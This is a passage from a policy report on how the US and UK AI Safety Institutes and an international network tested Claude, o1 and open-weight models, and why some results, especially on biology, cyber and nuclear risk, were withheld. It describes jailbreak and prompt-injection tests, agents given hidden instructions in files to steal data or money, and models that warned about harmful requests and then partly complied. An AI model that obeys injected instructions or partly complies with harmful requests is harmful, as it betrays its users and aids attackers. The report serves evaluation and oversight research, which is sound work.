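In the Claude report, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes found that the safeguards they tested would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious requests. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other public AI systems. Some of the test requests came from a public collection called HarmBench, and others from a private set that the UK institute wrote in consultation with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institutes published how often the attacks worked but did not name the methods. The o1 report has no safeguards section.

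### The two reports compared

| Domain and report | Institute | Test | Public or private | Results published | Details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, both reports | US AISI | LAB-Bench | Public | Scores for each set of questions, with a human baseline | None stated |
| Biology, both reports | UK AISI | Practical research tasks, otherwise undescribed | Not stated | None | All findings, the test design and the reason for withholding them |
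| Cyber, both reports | US AISI | Cybench, 40 tasks | Public | Pass@10 of 32.5% for Claude and 45% for o1, with results for each task | The expert reviewers' opinions on o1 |
| Cyber, both reports | UK AISI | 47 Capture the Flag tasks | 15 public, 32 private | Non-expert Pass@10 of 90% for Claude and 79% for o1, with scores by domain and level | The full private tasks and the details of human-assisted tests |
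| Software and AI development, both reports | US AISI | MLAgentBench | Public | Average scores of 57% for Claude and 48% for o1, with results for each task | None stated |
| Software and AI development, both reports | UK AISI | 14 task families | Mixed | Success rates for each family, with task descriptions | The full text of private tasks |
| Safeguards, Claude only | US AISI | HarmBench requests with jailbreaks | Public requests, public and private jailbreaks | Ratings of how helpful the answers were, and the full grading instructions | The names and wording of the jailbreaks |
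| Safeguards, Claude only | UK AISI | Several sets of harmful requests with jailbreaks | Mixed | How often the model complied | The private requests, and the names and wording of the jailbreaks |
| Safeguards, o1 | Both | No test reported | – | None | Unknown |

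## What did the wider network of institutes test together?

While the US and UK institutes were testing Claude and o1, they also worked with the other members of the Network. The Network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of the exercises covered biology, chemistry or nuclear science, but two included hacking tasks.

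| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the Network tested | Cyber results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, October to November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | No cyber tests |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | No scores published |
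| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Unnamed | Data leakage and fraud by agents in nine languages; hacking | Published |

### Members, aims and a new name

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. US AISI became its first chair when the members met in San Francisco in November 2024. The US Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the launch lists four areas of cooperation: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with a wide range of countries. No particular danger is named in these areas, so the founding aims neither require nor rule out work on weapons.

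The fact sheet also announces the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which US AISI leads, with experts from American bodies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber operations and conventional military capabilities. The US government therefore gave the most dangerous subjects to a group with no foreign members on the day the Network first met. The department does not describe this as a division of labour with the Network, but the Network's exercises are consistent with one.

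The Network took its present name when its members met in San Diego in December 2025. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the UK would coordinate the Network. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the Network's decision as part of the same trend.

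The network ran all three exercises before it changed its name, so the change can't explain its choice of tests. The US also remained a member. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

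### The first exercise and the missing six points

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says this pilot focused on exploring methods "rather than on producing novel or safety-oriented results".

The institutes used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model makes something up. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes acknowledged that models probably scored too high on the first two for the results to be informative, but they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

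The results on GSM8K showed why this needed practice. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. A program then compared the model's final answer with the correct one. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the US test and 94.8 per cent in the UK's, but only 89.9 per cent in Singapore's.

To find out why, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answer and the way the program extracted the final answer from the text. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. If the limit is too short, the model may be cut off before it reaches its answer, and a program that checks for "18" may reject "18 dollars". After the institutes aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

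Singapore's error rate had therefore fallen from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so more than 60 per cent of the errors it first counted came from the set-up, not the model. The US and UK had reported uncertainties of only 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points on their own scores. Such figures measure the effect of chance and do not detect problems in the marking.

The teams could find the problem because the model was open, the questions were public, and everyone could read the logs. Secrecy can make a joint result less reliable as well as less informative. If the questions had been secret ones about pathogens, an institute might have been unable to share its transcripts, and its partners would have had to guess why their scores differed.

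On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote their instructions differently. They measured the answers with the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "Lake Geneva" and the model writes "northern shore of Lake Geneva". Two of the model's five words match, so precision is 0.4. They include the whole correct answer, so recall is 1, and the F1 score is about 0.57.

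The UK got 73.3 per cent with basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5 per cent. The US had the model reason step by step, spent more time improving the instructions and got 82.7 per cent. No bug explained the differences this time. The British score shows how the model does with little help, while the American one is closer to what it can do with more careful prompting. The members found it useful to report the whole range.

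Only the US ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But US AISI had written the worked examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap. The members discussed the results and concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### The second exercise and its unpublished cyber scores

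The Network then ran an exercise in ten languages, which it presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages. They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 on requests involving privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. They also tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

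*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers took 699 English prompts from public datasets, and the institutes translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, making more than 6,000 new prompts. Another language model judged whether each response was acceptable. People who knew the language then checked the model's judgment, and their verdict counted if they disagreed with it.

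Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. The safeguards worked best for intellectual property and worst against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Telugu, a model sometimes warned the user about a harmful request and then gave part of the instructions anyway.

The human reviewers also found things that a test in English would have missed. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers of those languages would consider impolite. Models sometimes mixed Malay or Cantonese with a similar language. Literal translation also caused problems, since an English name left in a translated prompt makes the prompt a mix of two languages. However, most languages had only a few reviewers, and the scores come from a single run.

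None of these prompts was secret, and the institutes put the translated sets online. They did leave out the sensitive subject of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most of the prompts came from AILuminate, a public benchmark that includes those weapons among its 12 kinds of harm, but the Network used only the prompts on privacy, intellectual property and the two kinds of crime. It could have tested the safeguards against requests about weapons without writing new questions, although translating those requests into nine languages and publishing them might have been harder to justify.

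The UK led a separate cyber strand, which used Mistral Large. One test was Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks that US AISI had used on Claude and o1. The UK ran each task ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 attempts in total. The other was an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, each also run ten times, for 130,000 runs. Japan used the Cybench material to compare Japanese with English.

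The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives these totals but no success rates, and it doesn't describe the French prompts. The later report by Vij and colleagues has no cyber section. The public therefore doesn't know whether Mistral Large was better at hacking in English than in Korean, which the strand was meant to test.

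Unlike UK AISI on biology, the Network never states that it is withholding the cyber scores. They may have been uninteresting, since the open-weight models in the third exercise succeeded in only about one in ten attempts on Cybench, and at that level a small difference between languages would be hard to detect. That explanation works less well for the French benchmark, which has 13,000 prompts. France may have wanted to protect it from contamination or considered the content sensitive, but the Network gives no reason.

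The Network credits the US with input and analysis on the cyber strand, but neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the US as a participant.

### The third exercise and its agents

The Network presented its third exercise in Vancouver in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists nine participants, every member except the US. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), the US still attended the Vancouver meeting, and the cyber strand used a version of Cybench that the US government's CAISI had built.

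Singapore led the tests of fraud and data leakage. The participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or transferring money. They called the larger, closed model "A" and the smaller, open-weight model "B".

The tasks involved three kinds of risk. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle. For example, a user might ask it to post a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

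Model A passed an average of about 46 per cent of the tasks across the languages, and model B about 23 per cent. These poor results reflect a lack of skill as well as unsafe behaviour. To pass a harmless task, an agent had to complete it safely or ask a sensible question, so an agent that couldn't work the tools also failed. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed for reasons like this.

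A model can also look safe because it lacks the skill to carry out a harmful task. Canada's institute, which checked the Farsi results, found that model B did about eight percentage points better on data leakage in Farsi than in English. Judging by the transcripts, the models were worse at following the attackers' hidden instructions in Farsi. They also had more trouble using the tools, so they sometimes started a harmful task and could not finish it. The Canadian researchers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

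Automated grading was less reliable here than in the second exercise. The two models that served as judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, usually because they were too lenient. When a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classed the request as harmless.

The UK led the cyber strand, which tested two other open-weight models, E and F. It used Cybench and InterCode, an easier public set of 79 hacking tasks. The participants gave each model ten attempts per task and published the share of all attempts that succeeded:

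| Model | Cybench | InterCode |
|---|---|---|
| E | 10.5% | 67.5% |
| F | 8.2% | 56.5% |

In US AISI's tests the previous autumn, Claude had succeeded in 26.5 per cent of its attempts at the same Cybench tasks. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but models E and F were clearly far from the best available. Their averages understate what they could do with repeated tries. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others, so Pass@10 would give it a much higher score.

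The participants were more interested in how the testing conditions affected the scores. They removed tools, rewrote the instructions and changed how much text the models could process. Most of these changes made little difference. Model E used up its allowance in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance hardly helped because the model kept repeating actions that had already failed.

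Some of the failures were the testers' fault. In one InterCode task, four of the ten attempts failed because the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Scores on public benchmarks can be wrong in ways that people notice only by reading the transcripts, as had happened with GSM8K.

The report also contradicts itself about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed results, model E got worse at high temperatures and model F barely changed. The list of main findings reverses the two, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary for general readers, repeats the reversed version. The detailed results are more likely to be right because they include the underlying analysis. If the participants had named the models, anyone could have rerun the public tasks to settle the question.

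UK AISI says the exercise was more about methods than scores. Leaving out the models' names fits that aim and avoids a public ranking of companies' products. But it means readers can't use the results to decide whether a particular model is safe.

### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

The public record contains no fourth exercise. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists more guidance, especially on agents, as the next step. The US and UK institutes have continued to test models' hacking skills together, including Kimi K3's.

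The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. The document is for companies and other outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It covers tests graded by a program or another model, from choosing a benchmark to finding errors in the results.

Much of the advice deals with problems from the joint exercises. The Network recommends that testers divide a benchmark into three parts before improving the instructions they give the model. With 100 questions, they might look closely at three, use about 75 to compare different instructions, and keep the rest for the final score. If they tuned the instructions and scored the model on the same questions, the instructions could end up suiting only those questions. The American effort to improve the instructions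 for SQuAD2.0 shows how much such tuning can matter.

The document doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes safeguard tests, most matters specific to agents, assessments by subject experts and studies of human uplift. A government would need most of these to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The Network expects new testers to begin with automated evaluations, refers them to other guidance on agents and uplift, and may cover the excluded subjects later. It does not give secrecy as the reason for excluding them. It does suggest keeping questions or answers private, but to prevent contamination.

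The members had discussed the danger of publishing too much a few months earlier. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not agreed on what testers should share. They noted that openness about methods could help others reproduce dangerous capabilities, but that this was less of a concern with public benchmarks. Canada's institute has since written a paper on the subject for the Network.

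### Did the Network keep to less sensitive domains?

None of the Network's published joint exercises tested what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, even by proxy. US AISI had used public questions about ordinary laboratory work, but the Network did not repeat that approach. Members may have run a confidential exercise, but nothing they have published suggests that they did.

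The claim that the institutes wanted to stay away from national security subjects is only partly true of cybersecurity, which the Network describes as a national security domain. The Network tested hacking skills in two of its three exercises. In the third exercise, it published success rates, a detailed account of the methods and many examples of how the models failed.

An attacker would learn little from the published report, though, because Cybench's creators had already put its solutions online and the models were weak and unnamed. The French benchmark was the only cyber test that the Network describes as internal, and neither its questions nor its results are public. In practice, the members published cyber results when the tasks were already public.

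The language tests were also useful in their own right, not merely a safe substitute for more important work. A criminal can ask a model for help in any language, so a safeguard that works only in English is easy to get round. Testing safeguards in other languages takes people who can tell a clumsy translation from a natural request and a polite refusal from an evasive answer. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, and for the Hindi version Singapore's institute replaced references to M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with an Indian equivalent. When US AISI gave Llama its worked examples in English, the US and UK institutes had no comparable knowledge to draw on.

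The same expertise could improve tests of the most dangerous skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that public tests in these fields are mostly in English. Some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, so an English test may underestimate how much a model can help. Local conditions also affect the risk, because an answer about a biological agent is more dangerous in a country with few controls on who can buy the materials.

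Such tests would need people who know both the language and the weapons science, and the Forum considers the national institutes natural partners for finding them. But it warns that export controls may limit who can see the questions, and that every translator or translation service is another place they could leak. The range of countries and languages that is the Network's strength would therefore make a secret test harder to protect, even if all ten members had the security clearances and mutual trust to share one.

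## Did secrecy law and the division of work between agencies keep results out?

Secrecy law could explain the gaps in the joint reports. If other agencies ran the most sensitive tests and the results were classified, the institutes could not have published them. This explanation fits the lack of nuclear tests well, but it fits biology and cyber less well, because US AISI's own job included testing both outside the classified system.

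### How the US divided the testing

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. US AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, while other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. Biden set the deadlines in days, and the dates below are calculated from them.

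| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | US AISI | National Security Agency (NSA) | Ability to run tests by 21 February 2025 |
| Biological and chemical threats | US AISI | Department of Energy, Department of Homeland Security and US AISI to plan them | Plan by 22 May 2025, pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
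| Nuclear and radiological threats | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Ability to run tests by 21 February 2025, first evaluation by 22 April 2025 |
| Models acting harmfully on their own | US AISI | No agency named | None |

Biden told US AISI to share its unclassified findings with his national security adviser, other agencies and the developer, but did not require it to publish them.

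US AISI's share of the work included testing at least two unreleased models by April 2025 for their ability to help with cyber attacks and to speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The biology tests in the joint reports covered only ordinary laboratory research. The division of work therefore doesn't explain why US AISI left out weapons knowledge, though it still had several months to meet the deadline.

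Anthropic released the upgraded Claude two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so the memorandum cannot have determined what the institutes tested on that model. The Department of Energy had been testing earlier Claude models for nuclear risks since April, so Biden may have been confirming a division of work that the agencies already followed. OpenAI released o1 six weeks after the signing.

The classified biology work had barely begun when the joint reports came out. The agencies had until May 2025 just to write a plan for it. Any classified biology results the US government had for Claude or o1 in 2024 came from work outside this programme.

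In that plan, the White House also wanted safeguards so that other countries would not mistake an evaluation for the development of an offensive weapon. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised not to develop biological weapons, and a detailed test of whether a model can plan an attack with a pathogen could resemble weapons research. Secrecy would probably increase suspicion, so this concern does not clearly support withholding results.

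President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House called the old memorandum "an outdated document" that had burdened the adoption of AI. NSPM-11 mostly concerns the government's own use of AI, and it doesn't mention the Commerce Department or repeat NSM-25's division of testing between agencies. It directs the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security, with publication "where appropriate".

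### TRAINS and the nuclear tests of Claude

The TRAINS taskforce was meant to put NSM-25 into practice. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members also included the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories. The members were to develop tests and carry out risk assessments together. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

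The agencies that helped US AISI test o1, including the NSA, all belonged to TRAINS. The division between classified and unclassified work therefore didn't keep the security agencies out of the joint tests. Their experts could advise on public questions about laboratory work without revealing secrets. It is not public whether the agencies also ran their own classified tests on o1.

More is known about the nuclear tests run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on 14 November that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April. NNSA's experts tried to get the model to reveal dangerous nuclear information. They were also due to test the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot project that would run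 until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

Five days after the Axios story, the two institutes published their report on the upgraded Claude, without a nuclear section. A separate government programme was testing Claude models for nuclear risks at about the same time. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of those nuclear tests because they were sensitive, although it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

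Anthropic later wrote that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard for a company to assess alone. Its staff can ask a model how a weapon works, but they may not know whether the answer is right, and a government expert may not be allowed to tell them.

NNSA and Anthropic found a partial way round this problem. After about a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear subjects might be dangerous. Anthropic and the government used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in early tests, and began using it on real conversations with Claude. NNSA had put its secret knowledge into a form that a company could use, and Anthropic could publish the classifier's score, but the public still doesn't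 know how well Claude answered NNSA's questions.

The arrangement depended on good relations between the company and the government. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, Trump ordered a review of the Energy Department's contracts with the company. An NNSA spokesperson confirmed in the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the review covered all existing uses of Anthropic's technology.

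### How classification blocks sharing

In late 2024, the general American rules on classified information came from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. To see classified information, a person must pass an official check, sign a secrecy agreement and need the information for their work. A security clearance alone therefore doesn't give an NSA code-breaking specialist the right to read classified information about pathogens.

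Suppose that an American agency writes a test question based on a classified fact, and a British institute would like to include the result in a joint report. The secret spreads through the test materials in several steps:

1. The question and the answer key are classified because they contain the fact.
2. If the model answers correctly, the record of the test contains the fact as well. Any summary that repeats or paraphrases it is also classified.
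3. The agency must run the test on approved computers. It has to bring the model to those computers, since it cannot send the question over the internet to the developer.
4. Before British staff can see the material, the agency that produced it must consent, or the US must have another legal basis for sharing it, such as a treaty.
5. The British staff must protect the material and cannot normally pass it to a third country without American permission.
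6. Before the institutes publish, American officials have to declassify the material or approve a version without the secret.

The Americans likewise need a British agency's consent to release a secret it contributed. A report that draws on secrets from several governments needs approval from each of them, and one refusal is enough to remove a result.

The last step leaves the institutes some freedom, because a score such as "the model answered 12 of 40 questions" doesn't repeat any of the classified facts in the questions. Officials might still keep the score secret, since an attacker could use it to choose a model or take it as a sign that a certain method works. But they would have to judge the score separately, because the secrecy of the questions doesn't settle whether the score should be secret.

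Biden recognised in NSM-25 that such rules could hinder cooperation. The White House told defence and intelligence agencies to review their policies with several problems in mind, including "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners".

### Why nuclear weapons information has its own rules

US law has a separate category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data. Congress created it in 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and using those materials to generate energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it.

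Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision, which lawyers call being "born secret". Most other information can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it and an official decides that releasing it would damage national security. On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, even a weapon design that a private citizen works out from public physics is born secret.

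Courts have never fully settled whether the law can reach that far. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

The principle matters for AI because a model might also combine public facts into a secret one. A tester without a clearance could then create Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer. The government had considered this risk. In NSM-25, the White House told the Energy Department to build facilities that could use Restricted Data in tests, and to recommend any action needed to prevent its unauthorised disclosure. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a statement the department issued the day after Biden signed the memorandum,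 described the department and NNSA as leading work to understand and reduce the risks.

These rules make it very unlikely that a public report would include a realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge. But US AISI could still have asked Claude and o1 harmless textbook questions about nuclear physics, much as it asked them about DNA. The division of work is a more likely reason than secrecy that it did not, because nuclear risk was the Energy Department's responsibility.

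Private organisations are cautious about the subject too. The Frontier Model Forum warns on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that publications on AI and the making of nuclear threats may create "significant information and attention hazards", meaning they could give attackers useful knowledge or draw their attention to a method. The Forum therefore publishes such material only after experts have reviewed it.

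### What the UK can receive that other members can't

The 1946 law cut off most American nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Congress relaxed it in 1958, allowing the US to share weapons design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on weapons of their own. The UK had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before. On 3 July 1958, the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange secret information about nuclear weapons, including how they are designed and what possible enemies are capable of. Part of the agreement had to be renewed every ten years until the two governments made it permanent in 2024.

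The agreement allows the UK to receive results that the US could not show most other countries. But the UK must protect American Restricted Data and needs American consent to pass it on, including at a meeting of the Network. No public evidence shows that either government has used the agreement for tests of AI models. UK AISI belongs to a science department, while the Ministry of Defence is responsible for British nuclear weapons.

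The 1958 agreement covers only nuclear subjects, so it would not help the institutes share biology results. The US and UK have a general security agreement from 1961 for other secrets. They have also shared signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) since the 1940s. Australia and Canada, also Network members, later joined that arrangement.

Other members have fewer ways to receive US secrets. The EU can receive some under a 2007 agreement with the US on protecting each other's classified information, but it has no equivalent of the 1958 agreement. Many EU countries can receive limited nuclear information through NATO for defence planning, but the EU itself is not a NATO member. Singapore signed a nuclear agreement with the US in 2024, but it covers civil uses such as power stations and gives no access to weapons data. Kenya did not have even a civil nuclear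 agreement with the US when the Network began its work. Either country may receive other secrets from the US under separate arrangements.

A joint test involving all ten members can use only material that every member is allowed to see. The Network's choice of school mathematics, fraud and public hacking tasks is consistent with this limit, but does not prove that secrecy law drove the choice. A few members with closer ties could still have run a classified test among themselves.

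### UK AISI and the security agencies

UK AISI has had links with Britain's security agencies from the start. It grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board in 2023 included the deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, has advised UK AISI on its cyber tests.

In February 2024, before either joint test, UK AISI said that it aimed to publish a selection of its results. It said it would restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. National security was therefore one possible reason for withholding results, but UK AISI has not said which reasons applied to biology.

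A British government document can also be sensitive without being a state secret. The government classifies documents as Official, Secret or Top Secret, and most of its everyday work is Official. A department can decide not to publish an Official document because publication would spoil a test or embarrass a company. UK AISI keeps test questions private, as it did with 32 cyber tasks, but publishes the scores.

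The UK made the institute's security role more explicit when it renamed it in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

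### What changed in the US in 2025 and 2026

US AISI became CAISI in June 2025, and its work has since moved closer to the classified system. After renegotiating its earlier agreements with developers, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that these new agreements support testing in classified environments, and that specialists from across the government may take part through TRAINS. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

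By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public still could not use. The two joint reports of 2024 are therefore a small and unusual part of its work.

Four weeks later, the NSA gained a larger role. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies could share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't provide for a public report. NIST, which includes CAISI, has only an advisory role.

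The administration also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, ABC News reported. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so a lack of money might also limit what it can publish, but that would not explain an order to stop.

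Even the rules for the new tests are secret. The government finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director also would not name the companies taking part in the tests.

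By December, the government was restricting models as well as measuring them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more closely than the public knew. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The companies and the government kept the matter private for months before the NSA issued a public warning.

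These events came too late to affect the 2024 reports, but they show that the same subject can move from public to secret within two years. In 2024, US AISI published Claude's and o1's results on each of 40 hacking tasks. Two years later, the US measured cyber abilities in a classified process, while UK AISI still published detailed results on much more capable models. Both governments faced similar dangers, so the difference comes mainly from policy.

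### Gaps that the law doesn't explain

Some of the missing tests needed no secret material. Chemical weapons were part of US AISI's unclassified work under NSM-25, and the institute could have written harmless questions about ordinary chemistry, as others had done for biology. Neither joint report contains such questions. The Network had a public collection of prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but left them out of its second exercise. Secrecy law cannot explain either omission, although officials who handle classified subjects may avoid even the public parts as a precaution.

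The case of the UK's biology findings is less clear. They may have been classified, given UK AISI's links with the security agencies and its policy on publication. The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain security and defence information without permission. But neither institute has said that the findings were classified, or that another agency owned them or refused to release them.

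Two facts suggest that at least some of UK AISI's biology work was not secret in this sense. Both reports describe the tests as covering practical biological research, the same description US AISI used for its public questions. In December 2025, UK AISI also published biology scores from its own private questions, pooled across many models. However, it may have got permission to release them, or used different tests from the 2024 ones.

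It would help to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI saw the British biology results before release. If they did, either the results were not classified or the people who received them had security clearance.

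## Which other reasons could explain what was withheld?

When the institutes tested the upgraded Claude, UK AISI had not settled how much it could tell developers. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that the institute was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security. Anthropic may therefore have received only some of the British biology results, or none, even if nobody had formally classified them.

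Other reasons could have kept results out of the reports: fear of helping attackers, the need to protect the tests, the companies' interests, a lack of time, and diplomacy. Each of these reasons would leave different gaps in the reports.

### What UK AISI's policy allows

The closest thing to an official reason is UK AISI's policy of restricting proprietary, sensitive or national security information, set out in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

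That wording could cover almost any omission. UK AISI doesn't define "sensitive", say who decides, or promise to explain its decisions or review them later. The government was just as vague when it founded the institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from DSIT, the science department that runs UK AISI, says only that the institute will share its findings "appropriately".

UK AISI did publish some biology scores, though. In the same policy document, it reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023, but it did not name the models.

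### Misuse

Publishing a result could help someone do harm. How much it helps depends on whether the institute releases a question, a score or a transcript (the full record of what the tester and the model wrote).

A precise question about a weapon shows that a certain detail matters, even without the answer key. The danger remains after the tested model is obsolete, because the facts are still true.

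A score contains none of those facts, and its value to an attacker depends on how detailed it is. If one model gets 60 per cent on a broad set of biology questions and its rival gets 55 per cent, an attacker learns little, and could easily try both. The attacker would learn more from knowing that a model gets nine in ten questions right on one stage of a process but only two in ten on the next. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results could lead malicious actors to lines of research they would not have considered.

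Transcripts are the riskiest material to release. A transcript of a successful attempt contains the question, a worked answer and the prompts that produced it. Thurnherr warns that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can help people misuse it. Checking transcripts before release would also take a lot of work, since US AISI's cyber tests alone produced 400 attempts per model, each up to 100 messages long.

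An institute worried mainly about misuse would publish overall scores, withhold dangerous questions and transcripts, and be most careful where the possible harm is worst. UK AISI's cyber results look much like this. It published scores by domain and difficulty, described a few of its private tasks, and released no transcripts.

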